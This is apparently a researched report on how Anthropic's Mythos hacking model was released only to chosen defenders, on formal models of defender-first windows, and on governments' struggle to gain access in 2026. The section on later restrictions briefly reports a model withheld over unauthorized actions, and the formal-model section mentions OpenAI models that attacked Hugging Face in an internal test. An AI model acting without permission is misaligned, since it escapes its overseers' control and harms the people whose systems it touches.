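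An AGI could do most of the checking and patching, and Glasswing partners already use Mythos models to write repairs. The delay would then come mainly from maintainers deciding whether to trust the code and users deciding whether to install it. The first developer of AGI could therefore shorten a defender-first window in computer security by helping defenders fix flaws as well as find them. It is less clear how defenders in other fields would use early access, since a hospital, for example, would have no equivalent of a software patch to protect its patients from a new virus.

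### Objections to Glasswing

People who otherwise supported restriction worried about Anthropic's power to choose who got the model. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity. The first partners included some of the richest companies in the world and two large security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller competitors had to wait. Anthropic defended its choice by arguing that these companies' software affects the most people. At the launch, it also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, but six months later Anthropic was still choosing the members itself, with the US government helping to review those in the top tier.

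Small defenders also complained that the restrictions applied to them as well as to criminals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. A local hospital or a two-person security firm could therefore lose help it needed, as Hugging Face did when it was under attack. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced tools. It responded with the August products, $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects, and Defense Access, whose applicants it aims to answer within a few days. An organisation without security staff may still not know to apply.

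Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, dismissed the announcement as "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026). A month later, OpenAI offered its own hacking model only to security teams it had vetted. Some sceptics on Reddit thought Anthropic's model might be too expensive to sell widely, and its high price makes this a plausible additional motive. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to get attention, but thought the caution was justified in this case. The British tests and the repaired flaws support his view, and the fact that Anthropic could gain publicity from the danger doesn't show that the danger was invented.

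A stronger version of this criticism is that much of the work did not need Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Others were also finding some of the same flaws. Anthropic's ledger marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates by November, and maintainers had fixed at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. If Anthropic had released the model in April, attackers would therefore have gained less from its ability to find flaws than from its ability to turn them into attacks. The Firefox experiment showed by far the largest difference between Mythos Preview and its predecessor in that second skill.

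Glasswing also created a new theft risk, a collection of unrepaired flaws. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026), Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, called such a collection "a big target" for states and criminals. Anthropic publishes only a coded fingerprint of each flaw until it is safe to reveal the details, so the public ledger doesn't expose them. But the company and its partners must store the details somewhere, and a thief who got them would not need the model. The collection also becomes more valuable the longer repairs take.

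### Later restrictions

By the autumn, restricted access had become a normal part of releasing a powerful model. In September, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale but kept Mythos 5.1 for approved partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. On September 28, it stopped the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI was worried about unauthorized behavior by the model. Vetting customers does little to prevent such behavior, since a model may act without permission even when its user is honest.

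Anthropic went further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for preventing misuse improved. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause covers some of these models, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on new advanced models in general. In June, the company had gone from having no adequate safeguards to launching Fable 5 in a week. This time it held back finished products less than two weeks after its stock market debut, and Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News.

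In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company's good practice spreads to others because staff and customers come to expect it. OpenAI's vetted access is consistent with this, although OpenAI had its own business and safety reasons. Moonshot's release of K3 is a clear counterexample. The advocacy group ARI praised Anthropic's restraint over Mythos but said that such voluntary decisions are not a system of governance. Amodei agrees that they are not enough and wants regulators to be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model that fails safety requirements.

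The November pause applied only to customers, so Anthropic could still use the new models itself. It said it would wait 14 days after training a more capable model before using it for research into further capabilities. Amodei proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than the last. Without such a limit, a developer that withheld an AGI to protect the public could use it throughout the delay to build a stronger one.

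## A formal model of whom withholding delays

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders more time. That works only if withholding delays attackers longer than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models mathematically when this is true. A spy agency that can't get a model from its developer might steal it, distil it, buy access through a middleman, or wait for a foreign company to release an equally good one. A small water company has few of these options, so withholding a model could delay the water company longer than the spy agency.

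### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people outside the developer into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if the developer turns them away. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and misuse a model only if it is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that each protect their own systems.

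The developer already has the model and chooses one of four policies. Under controlled access, it decides who may use the model and never publishes the weights. With a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights on a date fixed in advance. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards that skilled users can remove or with hardly any restrictions. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. Adversaries and defenders respond to a restriction by deciding how hard to search for a substitute.

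### How much release adds for each group

Commey models each group's search for a substitute with a single success rate, λ (lambda). At a rate of 0.95 per year, the chance of finding one on any given day is 0.95/365, or about 0.26%. That chance never changes, so someone who has searched for a year without success is no closer than someone who has just begun. The average wait is 1/λ years. Commey uses 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. Both rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

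An actor with a 0.26% chance of success each day has a 99.74% chance of failure, and 0.9974 multiplied by itself 365 times is about 0.39. That is the chance of still having no substitute after a year. In general, the chance after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Let q stand for how much the model would add to what the actor can do. If the developer publishes the weights, the actor has all of q. If it withholds them, the actor can expect only q × (1 − e^(−λt)), since that is the chance of having found a substitute by then. Publication therefore adds the difference:

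q·e^(−λt)

After one year, this is about 0.39q for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50q for defenders. Opportunists have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so they gain nearly all of q.

Defenders gain more from publication here than sophisticated adversaries do, because defenders would otherwise have waited longer. Commey calls this access inversion, meaning that the restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access. The advantage is small at these rates, with adversaries finding a substitute first about 58% of the time. If defenders were the faster group, publication would favour the adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much access for adversaries as for defenders over a year.

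The AI model may also be more useful to one side than the other. Commey's main example sets q at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, publication adds more to the adversaries' direct capability than to the defenders' for the first seven months, and more to the defenders' after that. Zhang argues that open weights favour attackers in general. If so, the difference in q should be larger, and the defenders' gain would take longer to overtake the adversaries'.

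Publication may do more harm than good even where defenders gain more from it than sophisticated adversaries do, because opportunists gain too. Suppose that q is the same for everyone, and that a unit of capability does as much harm in a sophisticated adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's. After a year, publication has added 0.50 units of protection and 0.39 units of harm, a net gain of 0.11. But it has also given opportunists almost a full unit of capability. If they do more than about 11% as much harm with it as a sophisticated adversary would, publication does more harm than good overall. The calculation also leaves out irreversible damage.

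Commey's best real example of restrictions hampering a defender is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Afterwards, the company had to fall back on GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from the attack, which it could do only because Z.ai had published the model's weights. The attackers didn't need a substitute, because they were OpenAI models in an internal test and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

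### When control stops being worth its cost

To compare policies, Commey adds up harms and benefits over time and gives later ones less weight. The discount rate, ρ (rho), is 0.35 per year, so harm two years away counts about half as much as harm today. With this discounting, controlled access prevents a share ρ/(λ+ρ) of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. At λ = 0.95, that share is 27%. If adversaries needed only four months on average, λ would be 3 and the share would drop to 10%.

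The other effects of publication don't depend on λ, the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. As λ rises, control prevents less harm but burdens everyone else just as much, so there can be a single rate above which publication is better, though there may be none. If opportunists would do enough damage, or the permanent losses from publication are large enough, control is better even when every sophisticated adversary already has a substitute. Publication is better even when none of them could ever find one if its benefits are large enough.

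### The mathematics of a defender-first window

Early access helps only if defenders turn it into working protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes after τ (tau) years. Commey gives defenders a deployment rate, μ (mu), so deployment takes them 1/μ years on average.

The chance that neither side has finished by time t is e^(−μt) × e^(−λt), or e^(−(μ+λ)t). The chance that at least one side has finished before the window closes is therefore 1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ). Whenever the first of them finishes, the chance that it is the defenders is μ/(μ+λ), because that is their share of the combined rate. Multiplying the two gives the chance that defenders deploy in time:

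μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The table applies this formula to fast and slow defenders, first with Commey's rate for adversaries and then with an average wait of four months.

| Adversaries' average wait for a substitute | Defenders' average deployment time | Success in a six-month window | Success with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 3 months | 74% | 81% |
| 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 12 months | 32% | 51% |
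| 4 months (λ = 3) | 3 months | 55% | 57% |
| 4 months (λ = 3) | 12 months | 22% | 25% |

Faster deployment helps much more than a longer window. When adversaries wait only four months on average, extending a six-month window indefinitely raises the chance of success by two or three percentage points. Slow deployment is realistic for some defenders, because open-source maintainers fell far behind with Glasswing's reports. The formula treats all defenders as a single defender that either succeeds or fails, so it can't represent an outcome in which Firefox is safe but thousands of smaller programs are not.

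*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a similar contest in more detail and calculates how long the window should last. In each weekly round, an attacker tries to find a flaw or build an exploit, while a defender tries to find the flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it. Users then take another nine weeks to install the patch, based on the software industry's average repair time of 63 days. The paper estimates the chance of success at each step by having GPT-5.1 play five security specialists who judge the evidence from tests of each model.

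By their estimates, if both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready in about seven weeks on average and the defender ships a patch in about ten. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, it needs almost 12 weeks, so the defender usually finishes first. A public release speeds up both sides but leaves the attacker ahead, because the defender has more steps to complete. With two flaws to fix, the best early-access window for defenders using Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release. With one flaw, the best window was 12 weeks. These lengths also depend on the penalty assigned to delay, which the researchers had to choose because no public data exist. When they varied the estimated success rates for four successive model upgrades, some early access for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of the trials for each upgrade.

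Landolt and colleagues assume the attacker stays one model behind until the window closes. Under Commey's formula, a sophisticated adversary with a rate of 0.95 has a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 24 weeks, and one with a rate of 3 has a 75% chance. A 24-week window for Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have ended on September 22, when attackers could already download GLM-5.3.

Commey's model leaves out the help that defenders give attackers when they publish a repair. Landolt and colleagues include it by letting the attacker study a shipped patch to find the flaw. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that this danger is real, so the first defender to publish a repair can put slower ones at risk.

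### Which policy wins in the simulation

Commey then compares all four policies in a computer model in which large advantages for adversaries do disproportionate harm. With the main set of input values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.07, followed by immediate release with safeguards (−1.11), controlled access (−1.46) and release with minimal restrictions (−1.96). The units have no meaning outside the model, so the scores are useful only for comparing the policies.

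Because the inputs are guesses, Commey varied 11 of them across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights won in 43.8% of the combinations, a defender-first window in 32.1%, controlled access in 15.9%, and minimally restricted weights in 8.2%. These percentages measure how often each policy wins within the ranges Commey chose, not how likely it is to be right, and they depend heavily on those ranges. Controlled access won in about 6% of cases with narrower ranges and about 30% with wider ones.

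How often controlled access won depended most on the level of opportunistic misuse. It won in 0.8% of cases in the quarter with the least misuse and in 38.4% in the quarter with the most. The speed of sophisticated adversaries relative to defenders mattered less. Controlled access won in 25.7% of cases in the quarter where adversaries were slowest and in 11.4% in the quarter where they were fastest. The question in Commey's title, whom withholding delays, is therefore only part of the decision, and often the smaller part.

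Removable safeguards do well because Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by only 13%. By the paper's formulas, safeguards that deterred 14% of this misuse would still be better than minimal restrictions, but they would have to deter about 42% for immediate release to be better than controlled access. They may not deter that much, given how easily opportunists could download altered versions of gpt-oss and Llama.

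The result also depends on benefits that have little to do with security. Commey assigns safeguarded open weights 0.34 units of benefit a year and controlled access 0.08. The figure for open weights covers things such as privacy, competition and local control. If all four policies had equal benefits, controlled access would rank first. In a later version of the paper, Commey also varied these benefits and concluded that they and the permanent losses matter as much to the ranking as the speed of substitution.

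### Weak points in the assumptions

The list omits some realistic policies. Under Commey's version of controlled access, ordinary defenders have nothing until they find a substitute, but a real developer can sell them hosted access with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Every defender-first window also ends with publication of the weights, but Anthropic never published the weights of Mythos Preview, and a developer could keep a programme like Glasswing going indefinitely. With the main set of numbers, and with the yearly cost of delay discounted like the other costs, the paper's formulas give an indefinite programme a score of about −0.95, better than any of the four policies Commey compares.

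Commey also treats the adversaries' and defenders' searches as independent, although the same event often ends both. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, for example, spies and hospitals could download it on the same day. The frontier lag AISI measured in hacking suggests that such events may come sooner than Commey's average wait of 13 months. Commey warns, however, that the lag between two models is not the time a particular actor needs to get one working. Even if both can download a new open model on the same day, a criminal group with rented processors might use it within a week, while a hospital spends months finding staff who can run it. When Commey added such delays, publication became less attractive if defenders took longer than adversaries to start using the model.

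The model covers one capability at a time. In it, an actor either has an adequate substitute for that capability or has none. In practice, an actor might have a partial substitute, such as one that finds flaws but cannot carry out a whole attack.

Commey also assumes that the developer keeps to the policy and date it announces. A company that earns money from exclusive access has a reason to extend the window, and a government might forbid it to publish at all. Commey acknowledges that a developer's interests can differ from society's. A developer may restrict a model for longer than is useful because control brings in subscriptions and data, or publish too early because other people will bear the harm.

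The model's most serious weakness is its treatment of catastrophe. Commey assigns each policy a one-off penalty for irreversible losses, without deriving the chance of a disaster or the harm it would do. For safeguarded open weights the penalty is 0.38 units, less than a quarter of the ordinary harm expected under controlled access. If it were a little more than three times as large, controlled access would beat every window of up to two years, the longest Commey considers. The widest range in the paper doesn't go that high. Someone who thinks, as Greenblatt does, that a rare pandemic accounts for nearly all the expected deaths from open models would start with a much larger penalty and get a different answer from the same equations.

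### Applying the model to a first AGI

A constant rate of substitution would poorly describe the months after someone builds the first AGI. At first there would be no equivalent to buy or download, so an outsider could get AGI only by stealing or copying the original. Then a second developer would finish its own system, and if it published the weights, everyone's chance of getting an equivalent would jump at once.

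How much the timing of that jump varies matters, as well as its average. If no adversary could get a substitute for exactly four months and then all of them could, defenders who needed three months on average would succeed 74% of the time. In the table, where adversaries also wait four months on average but some succeed in the first week, the figure is 55%. A first developer that could rule out theft would therefore have a more useful head start than the average suggests, though defenders who needed a year on average would still succeed only 28% of the time.

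Whether a second developer would publish depends on the race between companies, which Commey leaves out. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each company wants to be as far ahead of its best competitor as possible. A company publishes if outsiders' help advances it more than publishing advances its strongest rival. A company far behind has little to teach the leader, so it has the most to gain from publishing. The model counts only scientific progress, not misuse or military value. Still, like Moonshot's release of K3, it suggests that the first open AGI would come from a company trying to catch up.

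An AGI would also bring many capabilities at once, each with its own rates. Defenders might use it to repair most important software in three months, but need years to build vaccine factories and screen orders for dangerous DNA. The developer can choose only one date for publishing the weights. If it waits for the slowest field, defenders in the others go without their own copies for years. If it publishes once the software is repaired, it gives opportunists help with biology before the defences there are finished. It could avoid part of this conflict by offering hosted access field by field, but Commey's model doesn't include this option.

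Commey's three groups are all outsiders, so none of them represents a developer or government that abuses its own exclusive access. The model accounts for such abuse only through a penalty for the dangers of a controlled system, including theft from the developer and political capture, and Commey sets this penalty to zero in the main example. When Commey varied the penalty, controlled access was the better choice in 23.8% of cases in the quarter with the lowest penalties and 9.9% in the quarter with the highest. With a first AGI, this penalty could be as large as the one for publication, since whoever controlled the system could use the whole delay to gain power over everyone still waiting for a substitute.

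## Governments seek access to Mythos

In Commey's model, outsiders who can't get a system from its developer look for a substitute. A government can also press the developer for the system itself. American agencies began pressing Anthropic for Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement on April 7, 2026, and officials in Europe, India and Japan soon followed.

### What a state gains from early access

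Governments run a lot of old software and are responsible for protecting banks and power grids that run even more. The US Departments of Energy and the Treasury could use Mythos to learn where companies and local authorities are vulnerable, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). An unnamed official told Axios that people at the Department of Energy wanted Anthropic's tools because they were "worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid".

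Tests on US government networks suggest how valuable early access can be. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on June 11 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government systems. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports a milder account from an unnamed official, who said the model had found certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Even on that account, a hostile state that ran the same search first would have had a list of flaws to target.

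Finding software flaws is just as useful for offence. If an intelligence agency finds a flaw in its own copy of Windows, the same flaw is in its adversary's copy, and the agency can either report it to Microsoft or keep it for later use. The NSA has reportedly tested Mythos on Microsoft software (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). It is unknown whether the agency has also used the model to attack anyone.

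Governments wanted Mythos mainly for security, and economic advantage mattered less. It would matter far more with AGI, because a country whose companies had the system months before anyone else could use it for design, research and administration while foreign competitors were still paying people to do that work. Governments would also have reason to fear that another state would gain these advantages first. A government might therefore want access even if only to find out what an enemy could do with the system.

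### Will governments take control of AGI?

In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Seth Herd (2025), who writes about AI alignment, argues that governments will want to control AGI, and keep it from others, once they take it seriously. Herd thinks the incentive is greater than for any earlier military technology except perhaps nuclear weapons, because AGI could invent new weapons faster than people can. If it could also improve itself, the first state to have it might be able to dictate terms to all the others. Herd expects national security officials to recognize this before elected politicians.

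A government could gain access without nationalising the developer. Herd imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading company and politely asking to follow its progress, while mentioning that they hope the matter won't have to become official. Laws on exporting military technology would back up the request, and Herd thinks they are broad enough to make a court fight unwise. This legal claim is the weakest part of the argument, because Herd admits to having no expertise in government or law and relied partly on two AI models' summaries of the law.

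A more serious problem is that if an AGI improved itself quickly, officials might not understand what it was until it had spread or its developer had become too powerful to control. Herd concedes this, and also that a government can do little about research in other countries. By Herd's account, states slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and missile technology moderately, but failed to control cryptography. Like cryptographic software, an AGI is a file that anyone can copy, but making one from scratch takes a large industrial effort, as it does with nuclear weapons. A government would therefore have its best chance of controlling AGI before anyone published or stole the weights.

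Herd does not claim that government control would be good. Such control would leave fewer groups with AGI, and so fewer chances for one of them to release it carelessly or use it to attack. But it could also give a few officials enormous power and turn a race between companies into a race between the United States and China. Herd expresses hope that the two countries might cooperate to keep AGI from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, but everyone else would still depend on the good will of two governments.

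The response to Mythos supports part of this argument. Officials took an interest as soon as they saw a concrete capability, and they used informal pressure before the law. But Herd mostly treats a government as a single actor with a single aim, and in 2026 different parts of the American government wanted different things.

### The American government as customer and gatekeeper

In February, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it was using Mythos anyway, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One said other parts of the department were using it too. The NSA did not respond to Axios, and it later declined to comment on the tests that Warner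 described. Warner's statement was second-hand, but it is the strongest public evidence that the agency had the model because a named senator made it at an open hearing.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has the clearest defensive role of any agency, helping companies that run power plants, banks and other essential services to protect themselves. Anthropic had briefed it about Mythos, but two sources said it had no access two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether this was why it had been slower than the NSA. The NSA got early access and could use it quickly, but it isn't necessarily the agency that protects the most people.

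In mid-April, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to discuss government use of the model. Both sides called the meeting productive. But at the end of the month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to around 120. The Wall Street Journal first reported the opposition, and Bloomberg confirmed it with an unnamed official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

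The official gave two reasons. More users meant more opportunities for misuse, and Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's work. The second reason meant the government was competing with the companies on the waiting list for computing power. Anthropic rejected that reason on the record, telling Axios in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint". It did not deny that the White House had objected, and said it was talking with the government about "bringing additional parties in".

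The White House's objection did not last. Anthropic worked with the US government and others for several weeks before expanding access in June, which brought the total to about 200. Five weeks earlier, the White House had thought 120 was too many. Anthropic did not explain what had changed, but the government had at least gained a part in discussing who would get access.

### Britain and the European Union

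Britain was in a much better position than the EU, which had no body comparable to Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute tested Mythos and published the results in April, and British intelligence officials said they had access through it, according to Axios. The institute may have got early access because its specialists could tell Anthropic how dangerous the model was.

German officials were among the first to complain. The Star's *Mythos access must be granted on level playing field, Nagel says* (2026) reports that on April 21 Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said Anthropic should share the model with affected institutions and not only with big American companies. His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises German banks, wanted the European Commission and national governments to make an official request to Anthropic "or rather the United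 States". StratNews Global's *EU Should Seek Access To Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Theurer said banks understood the threat but needed to run the model to find out which of their weaknesses it would expose.

The Eurogroup, the finance ministers of the countries that use the euro, discussed the problem on May 4 without reaching a solution. JPMorganChase was then the only bank that Anthropic had named as a partner. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* also reports dissent from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which warned that immediate, broad access could endanger banks by giving their security teams more findings than they could handle. The backlog of unfixed flaws in open-source software partly supports that warning. Still, a bank that owns its code can decide how much of it to scan at once, so the risk is a better argument for giving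 banks access gradually than for denying it.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission in May offering it access to the company's cybersecurity model. The Commission accepted this substitute but kept asking for Mythos. At the end of the month its officials planned a trip to San Francisco to press Anthropic for access, according to Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. An unnamed source said any agreement would probably need the US government's approval.

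On June 1, the Commission confirmed to CNBC that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic, according to PPC Land (2026). However, Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that a spokesperson for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said the two sides were still negotiating the conditions. Heise also cites unnamed people who said one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This concern is reasonable under any hosted arrangement, because a government that scans its networks with a model on foreign servers may reveal its weak points to the company that runs the servers, and possibly to that company's government.

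On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreigners from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic and the EU had not yet settled the terms of access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On July 1, the European Commission said the offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, for defensive purposes only, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, so most of the defender-first window had passed while ENISA's access was being negotiated.

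### India and Japan

In India, the payment firms One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs sought access before the government did. They wanted to use Mythos to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026), published on April 17. By the end of April, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had confirmed that the government was talking to the US administration, Anthropic and organisations that already had the model, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026).

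The June expansion included some Indian organisations in banking, telecoms and cybersecurity. Officials told reporters that there were fewer than ten and that the country's big IT services companies were not among them, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* points out that India belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, both of which also received access. A formal alliance with the United States therefore helped but was not essential.

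Japan's three largest banks took their request for Mythos to the US government. Their officials met Bessent on May 12 during his visit to Japan, and the American side indicated that it would look favourably on giving them the model, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. One unnamed source told Reuters that the banks would have it in about two weeks, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). The banks declined to comment. The Financial Times obtained a list of countries in the June expansion from another unnamed source, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The list included Japan but did not name the organisations, so it is uncertain whether the three banks were among them.

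### Who had to give permission

Anthropic could refuse anyone access to Mythos because it kept the weights, but it may not have been free to grant access to whomever it chose. According to PPC Land, unnamed people told CNBC that Anthropic had informed the Commission that it needed US permission to share Mythos. They also said the US government generally opposed sharing it with other governments because it wanted to remain the leader in AI. Public evidence also suggests that the US government had a say in who got access. Anthropic acknowledged discussing new members with the government, and Japanese bankers took their case to the Treasury secretary.

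But no known law required this permission in April and May. President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI ruled out using its new testing framework to require licences for AI models. Anthropic still had good reasons to comply. It was fighting the Pentagon in court, it wanted to work with the rest of the government, and the government could use export controls against it. This is close to the informal pressure that Herd described, backed by the possibility of legal action.

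On June 12, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving anyone abroad, or any foreigner in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). While the order was in force, a foreign government needed the consent of both the company and the US government to gain access, and the EU held talks with the White House about restoring it, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, but at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 again, according to Techzine.

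A developer that chooses controlled access for its AGI may therefore soon lose control over who gets it. It can plan to serve twenty governments on equal terms, but the government of the country where its staff and offices are can forbid the plan. The excluded governments may then blame the developer for a decision it did not make.

### Permission and computing capacity

Foreign governments lacked permission to use Mythos. A government can grant or withdraw that permission in a day, but American officials also feared a shortage of computing power, which takes longer to supply. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the president's AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, and the company's new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to provide more.

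It's hard to tell how serious the shortage was. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was considering raising money partly to pay for the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale, which suggests capacity was a concern, at least for the future. But the company had room for 150 new organisations in June. The White House may have overestimated the problem, or it may have found a technical objection easier to make in public than an outright claim to priority.

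The competition would be fiercer with AGI, because a security team needs only so many scans of its code, while a government could find work for almost any number of artificial experts. Suppose a developer has enough chips to run a million copies, and its own government demands 700,000 of them for intelligence, weapons research and cyber defence. Allied governments, hospitals and paying customers would have to share the other 300,000. Most of them would get very little work out of AGI, though all would formally have access to it.

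If the weights were published, governments wouldn't need permission to use the model, but they would still need chips to run it. The EU relies on non-EU countries for 70% of its cloud computing, according to Fortune (2026), so it would still be in a weak position. If European ministries ran a downloaded AGI on American-owned servers, the US government might still be able to order the owners to stop serving them.

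### Building a substitute

The June order gave many governments a reason to rely less on American models. Fortune reported that politicians were anxious about what some called a "kill switch", and that the order revived calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under a country's own control. The Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners and Europe needed more technological independence, according to Euronews (2026).

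Within weeks, on July 7, the European Commission published an action plan, summarised in *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan promised a centre for evaluating advanced models by 2027, a competition to develop European AI for cybersecurity, and rules for how European organisations should get access to the best models. It also advised organisations to start finding and fixing flaws with tools they could already get, including open-source models. Two days later, the Eurogroup invited the head of Mistral, the French AI developer, to a discussion of how to develop AI in Europe, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

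India responded similarly. In June, its top technology official, S. Krishnan, asked the United States for assurances against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs", according to a report listed in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). By July, the IT ministry was building its own capability to test critical software instead of waiting for Mythos 5, according to Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026).

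These are mostly plans, and Europe wanted its own AI industry long before Mythos, so the order probably strengthened an existing policy more than it created a new one. Developing a leading model also takes years of investment and large numbers of chips. Open models such as Kimi K3 are available immediately, and nobody can withdraw them. This makes them attractive to a government that has just lost access to an American model, even if they are some months behind and come from China. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government in a letter that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to SecurityWeek. If the signatories were right, excluded states could replace much of what they had lost.

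A state denied access to the first AGI would have no rival developer, such as OpenAI, to offer it an alternative, and no equivalent model to download. It could start building its own, but if open models stayed only a few months behind the frontier, an open AGI would probably appear before a new national project had finished its data centres. The government would have to decide whether it could accept being without AGI for those months.

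## Washington decides who may use new models

Foreign governments had to ask Washington for access to Mythos because an American company had built it. During 2026, American officials also claimed a say in how their own agencies could use AI models and when the public could use new ones. Congress had not passed a law giving them power over releases, so they relied on contracts, export controls and requests that companies found hard to refuse.

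### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding to fire. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputes it.

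In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and permit it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. If he was right about surveillance, a promise to obey the law would do little to protect Americans. An agency that may legally buy people's location records, for example, could have a model combine them with other data into a profile of every citizen.

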